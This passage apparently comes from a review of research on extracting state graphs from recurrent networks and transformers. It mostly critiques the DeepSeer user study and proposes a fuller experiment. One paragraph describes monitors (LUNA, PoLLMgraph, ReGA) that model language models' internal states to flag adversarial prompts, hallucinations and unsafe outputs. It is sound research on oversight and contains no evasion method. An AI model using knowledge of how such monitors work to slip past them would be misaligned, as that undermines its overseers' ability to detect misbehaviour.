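Such a graph would probably suit some tasks much better than others. In *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (2024), Mamba learned every "star-free" language tested and generalised well to longer strings. The automata for these languages never need to count in cycles, unlike the one for the odd-or-even task. The paper's theoretical construction for star-free languages keeps the hidden state within fixed bounds, which is promising for a finite graph. Mamba also learned languages that require a counter, but the construction for those lets values in the hidden state grow without limit, so a finite graph would fail as it did on a's and b's.

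Transformers have no hidden state that passes from one word to the next, so building a state graph requires choosing something else to serve as the state. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) uses an encoder, a transformer that reads a whole text at once, and treats its vector for the string so far as the state of a continuous machine. It applies a version of the L* method to extract an automaton. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) extracts automata that give an output in every state. It argues that if a network faithfully implements an automaton, then extraction must be possible. This is reasonable, but a model trained on ordinary text may not faithfully implement an automaton.

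With large language models, the aim has mostly shifted from explaining the network to detecting abnormal behaviour. In *LUNA*, Song, Xie and colleagues (2023) grouped the internal states of three language models and fitted Markov chains and related models to the transitions. They judged the fitted models by how well they detected abnormal behaviour, such as responses to adversarial prompts. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the score for those prompts reached 0.83. *PoLLMgraph* (2024) used a similar approach to detect hallucinations, which are confident statements that are false, and one version scored between 0.84 and 0.87.

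These results are useful, but they don't show that the graph is faithful to the network. A warning system only has to distinguish good runs from bad ones reliably, and a crude grouping of states can be enough for that. Song and colleagues tried 180 combinations of settings and found that the choice strongly affected the quality of the abstract model. Their measures of quality were related to detection performance in different ways, so a graph that scores better on one measure doesn't necessarily perform better at detection.

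The arrows in these models usually carry less information too. *ReGA* (2025), which builds a Markov chain to flag unsafe prompts and responses, does not label its arrows with tokens because a language model's vocabulary is too large. The arrows record how often one abstract state follows another. Without tokens on them, nobody can run the graph on a new prompt independently of the language model and compare the two paths.

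## Whether state graphs help people find and explain errors

A state graph that is wrong about some inputs can still help a developer find a real fault, and a faithful graph can be too hard to read, so only experiments with people can show whether developers work better with state graphs. Wang and colleagues ran such an experiment on DeepSeer, their state-graph tool. Its users did much better than users of LIME, but it is unclear how much the graph itself contributed.

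### What developers ask for

Wang and colleagues wanted DeepSeer to give both global and local explanations. They cite a survey of 197 developers in which, by their account, 61% of responses mentioned the importance of global explanations and 65% of respondents considered local ones important. Kaur, Nori and colleagues ran that survey for *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), but they don't describe asking which kind of explanation people value. Participants studied charts from one of two tools, then chose from a list what they thought the tool could do. The 61% and 65% probably come from that list. If so, they measure what participants believed about two tools that offer both kinds of explanation, not whether participants wanted either kind.

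There is better evidence that developers want both global and local explanations. *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2024) found that some people debugging a model concentrated on individual errors, while others concentrated on its overall accuracy. They also needed to see several inputs that the model got wrong in a similar way, because a single case is rarely enough to identify the cause. DeepSeer can help because its users can search for all the texts that follow the same path through the graph.

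### The DeepSeer experiment

Wang and colleagues recruited 28 graduate students at the University of Alberta. Most had worked with machine learning for two to five years, but 12 had less than a year's experience with recurrent networks, and 25 had never used a debugging tool for deep learning. Half used DeepSeer and half used LIME, which explains one prediction by fitting a linear model around it. Both groups could search the same table of training and test examples. The LIME version had no state graph or list of common patterns, and apparently no intermediate predictions.

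Each participant studied either the Quora question classifier, which was 89% accurate on test data, or the news classifier, which was 88% accurate. DeepSeer displayed each as a graph of 40 states. After a short tutorial and some practice, participants had 30 minutes to explore their classifier and write down what they learned about its behaviour, what faults they found and how they would improve it. They then had ten minutes to explain five misclassified texts.

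In the first task, DeepSeer users gave 53 correct insights (3.8 per person) and LIME users gave 21 (1.5 per person). One DeepSeer user noticed that the network depended heavily on the second half of a sentence, and another that it often confused business with science. Only two LIME users described the network's global behaviour. Five DeepSeer users and two LIME users noticed that the network forgot earlier words, and they suggested adding attention. This last difference is weak evidence, because chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in DeepSeer's favour about one time in five.

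The table gives the average results per person for the five misclassified texts.

| | Questions: DeepSeer | Questions: LIME | News: DeepSeer | News: LIME | Both: DeepSeer | Both: LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable explanations | 4.3 | 2.7 | 4.3 | 1.1 | 4.3 | 1.9 |
| Words correctly blamed | 5.3 | 2.7 | 4.6 | 1.4 | 4.9 | 2.1 |
| Words wrongly blamed | 0.8 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 0.9 | 3.5 |

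About 84% of the words that DeepSeer users blamed were correct by the researchers' standard, compared with about 38% for LIME users. All three overall differences are far too large to be due to chance.

One DeepSeer user gave a kind of explanation that no LIME user gave. The network first predicted sports because of the word "football", but at "UK", the participant wrote, "the state transits to 'world' [related state] and got stuck there." This explanation describes a sequence of events, which a list of word scores can't do. But it doesn't prove that the network was stuck, because the rest of the article may not have contained enough about sports to change the prediction. The participant could have checked by adding more sports words at the end.

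Both groups took about 28 minutes on the first task and just over nine on the second. This was nearly all the time allowed, so the comparison is a poor test of whether either tool is faster. DeepSeer users reported more mental demand, with a median of 5 out of 7, compared with 4 for LIME users. LIME users explained fewer than half as many errors, but the groups didn't differ significantly in how well they thought they had done, so developers' own impressions are a poor guide to whether a tool has helped them.

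### Which part of DeepSeer helped

The first task favoured DeepSeer because it concerned the network's overall behaviour, while LIME was built to explain single predictions and isn't designed for recurrent networks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge both limitations. They tried to use two tools made for recurrent networks, LSTMVis and RNNVis, but couldn't run them on their models because the software was out of date.

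The comparison would have been fairer if LIME users had also received some global information. *Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2022) explains that many common tools already produce makeshift global scores by averaging the absolute size of each feature's local scores. Such averages could have shown LIME users which words mattered most across the dataset, but they would still have missed behaviour that depends on the hidden state, as the averages for the odd-or-even network did. Replacing LIME with SHAP, a popular tool based on Shapley values, might not have helped, since *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) found that people predicted a model's decisions better with LIME than with SHAP.

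The second task was a fairer comparison, because LIME is designed to explain single predictions, but the marking is a concern. Two of the researchers worked out the causes of the five errors by inspecting the network's hidden states and the training data, then compared participants' answers with their own. DeepSeer gives its users similar evidence about hidden states, so they were more likely to reach the same diagnosis. Wang and colleagues also do not mention hiding from the markers which tool each participant had used, and an answer that refers to "state 20" would reveal it anyway.

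Two of the researchers judged the insights from the first task, and their judgments had an agreement score of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement. This doesn't rule out bias, since two people who expect the same result may make the same mistakes.

Deleting each word blamed for an error and rerunning the network would recheck the second task without relying on the researchers' diagnoses. This test would favour LIME, which also works by removing words, so DeepSeer's advantage would be much more convincing if it still did better.

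The most serious gap is that nobody used DeepSeer without its graph. Wang and colleagues suggest such a comparison as future work. For now, the only evidence about the separate parts comes from the 14 DeepSeer users' ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Part of DeepSeer | Median rating | Users who found it useful |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate predictions | 7 | 14 of 14 |
| State graph | 6 | 11 of 14 |
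| Pattern summaries | 6 | 9 of 14 |

Intermediate predictions, a local view, did better than both global views. Four users found the graph at least slightly overwhelming, and only seven found interacting with it useful.

Participants could also have made some of their best observations without the graph. A confusion matrix, a table showing which classes a model mistakes for each other, would have shown that the network confused business with science, and five participants asked for one. The colours of the words alone would have shown the prediction change from sports to world news at "UK" and stay there. But the graph probably helped the participant who described the network as stuck. They also said it had entered a state "not quite related to sports", a judgement that depends on knowing which words and phrases usually go with that state.

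The results for the two networks also suggest that intermediate predictions may account for much of the help DeepSeer gave users in explaining errors. Users explained the same number of errors for both networks, although the graph matched the news classifier much less closely than the question classifier. Intermediate predictions come directly from the network, so a less faithful graph doesn't make them less accurate. The evidence is weak, because only about seven people used DeepSeer with each network and the texts differed between networks.

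### Earlier visual tools

Researchers had built visual tools for recurrent networks before DeepSeer, but had tested them less thoroughly with users. *LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) plots each entry of the hidden state as a line along the text. When a user selects a phrase, the tool finds the entries that stay above a chosen threshold throughout it, then searches for other passages where the same entries are active. In a language model trained on newspaper text, selecting a noun phrase returned almost only other noun phrases. The researchers confirmed with a separate analysis that the network's hidden states distinguished noun phrases from verb phrases.

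Strobelt and colleagues evaluated LSTMVis through examples, users' comments and web traffic. The site had about 5,600 visitors in its first week, but only about 10% of users tried the online demo, and most of those explored only the datasets in the introductory video. These figures measure interest in the tool. A better sign of its usefulness is that a researcher working on DNA used it to discover that most of the capacity of one layer in a network was unused.

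LSTMVis had also tried starting from a global view, but found that such overviews "did little to reveal interpretable patterns" in large datasets. The overviews were summary statistics and projections of the hidden states, which lack the labelled nodes and arrows of a state graph, but this is still a reason not to assume that a global picture of the hidden states will help.

*Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) introduced RNNVis, a tool that groups entries of the hidden state that respond to similar words and displays those words as clouds. An expert used it on a GRU that classified Yelp reviews and noticed that "bad" and "worst" were missing from the negative cloud. The training data turned out to contain about three positive reviews for every negative one. After the team balanced the data by repeating negative reviews, test accuracy rose from 88.6% to 91.9%.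 Some of that gain could be spurious if copies of the same review ended up in both the training and test data.

The RNNVis team then asked four other people, two researchers and two graduate students, to compare the old and new networks and guess which was better. All four were right, but there was a 1 in 16 chance of that by luck. The question was also easier than those in the DeepSeer study, since a developer can find the better network by measuring accuracy. One of the four at first mistook the groups of entries for layers of the network.

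*Visual analytics tool for the interpretation of hidden states* (2021) describes a system that plots hidden states as points on a plane, draws each text's trajectory through them and colours every word by its intermediate prediction. Its developers show the prediction for one film review jumping to positive at an actress's name. The same network classified a negative review as positive after the review's closing words praised a different film. These are plausible diagnoses of the kind DeepSeer users made, but they were made without a state graph. The system would therefore make a good rival to DeepSeer, but its developers demonstrated it with examples, not a user study.

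Some research on state graphs does not test whether people understand them. *DeepCover* (2024) extracts state machines to test and monitor recurrent networks, and it treats state machines as an interpretable type of model "without direct human evaluation". That assumption may be reasonable for a machine with four states, but it is less safe for one with 40 states and hundreds of arrows.

### Evidence since 2023

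Few controlled studies have compared global and local explanations of recurrent networks, so most of the newer evidence comes from related fields. *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree* (2023) compared the two kinds of explanation in a study with human participants, but it used decision trees for patient data, and decision trees have no hidden state.

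Programs that learn to act by trial and error are a closer match, because their behaviour also unfolds over many steps. Researchers often explain such a program globally by showing people selected clips of its behaviour. According to *From Actions to Words* (2025), these clips help people predict what the program will do, but people's interpretation depends heavily on which clips they see. DeepSeer's labels could cause a similar problem, since they show only the most frequent words and phrases for each node.

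Local explanations can add to such a summary, depending on the type. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) reviews studies that combined the two. People did better when the researchers added a breakdown of each action's expected rewards, while heatmaps of the program's attention helped less. This fits the idea that DeepSeer's global and local views work well together, but the result for one pair of views may not hold for another.

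A good summary can improve people's answers as well as their opinions. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), 20 people used two types of summary of how a team of programs worked together, then answered questions about the team's behaviour. They answered better with the new type. Both types were global, so the experiment didn't compare global with local explanations.

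Researchers are also trying to combine global and local explanations for time series. *Visual Explanations with Attributions and Counterfactuals on Time Series Classification* (2023) builds a global map by plotting the attribution scores of every sample in a dataset, and *L2GTX* (2026) builds global explanations out of local ones. *CoLaX* (2026) argues that a local pattern is ambiguous without the context of the whole sequence. It supports its method with benchmark tests of faithfulness, which don't measure whether the method helps people find more errors. Interpretability tools have had "mixed success in practice" (Naqvi, 2026), so there is little reason to assume that it does.

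### An experiment that could settle the question

The most useful experiment would give four groups different versions of the same interface. Every version would include the searchable examples, a confusion matrix and averaged word scores. The first group would get only these, the second would also get intermediate predictions, the third the state graph, and the fourth both. The most important comparison is between the second and fourth groups, because it measures what the graph adds for people who can already see how the prediction changes from word to word.

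A fifth group of developers could use both views with the word labels shuffled among the graph's nodes. If they did as well as developers who saw the correct labels, the labels couldn't be what helped. Kaur and colleagues similarly rearranged the feature names on their charts so that the least important features appeared to matter most. People who saw these charts were less confident in the model, but they rated it just as ready for use and were no more likely to voice suspicions.

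The researchers should also plant the errors themselves, so that they know the causes in advance. Kaur and colleagues did this with census data, for example by changing the age to 38 for a tenth of the high earners. Only four of 11 data scientists noticed, and one of the others saw the odd spike at 38 and decided that it "makes sense". On average, participants identified 2.5 of the six issues in the study. For a recurrent network, the planted faults should include some that unfold over several steps:

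| Fault | How to plant it | What should reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading word | Add an invented brand name to many positive training reviews | Word scores |
| Order effect | Reverse the training label only when one chosen word comes before another | Intermediate predictions, perhaps the graph |
| Forgetting | Reset the hidden state to its starting value at a chosen word | Arrows from many nodes back to the starting node |
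| Getting stuck | Move the hidden state to a fixed point at a chosen word and hold it there | A node that the network never leaves |

The researchers would need to confirm that each fault causes errors before showing it to anyone. If state graphs have a special advantage, it should be largest for forgetting and getting stuck. With either fault, intermediate predictions can look like those for a review that changes its tone, but the graph can show many different texts arriving at one state.

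Planted faults also make the marking fairer. Someone could remove any mention of states or tools from the answers, and independent markers could then compare each answer with a key written in advance. Participants could also predict how the network will classify new texts, or write a text that triggers the fault, and running the network would show whether they were right. The time taken to find each fault would be more informative than the length of the session. As Kaur and colleagues did, the researchers should register their planned comparisons before analysing the results.

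Such an experiment would need far more people than the DeepSeer study. With 14 people per group, a difference must be about 1.1 standard deviations or larger for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The graph's own contribution is probably smaller than the gap between DeepSeer and LIME. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation with the same probability would take about 64 people per group, or 320 for all five groups. A study of this size is realistic, since Kaur and colleagues collected 253 responses to a roughly 44-minute online survey and kept 197.

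The participants should be practising developers. In Kaur and colleagues' survey, people with more experience of machine learning read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. Experience made no significant difference among DeepSeer's users, but there were only 14, all students. Developers who already have their own ways of finding errors might gain less from a state graph, or might use it better.
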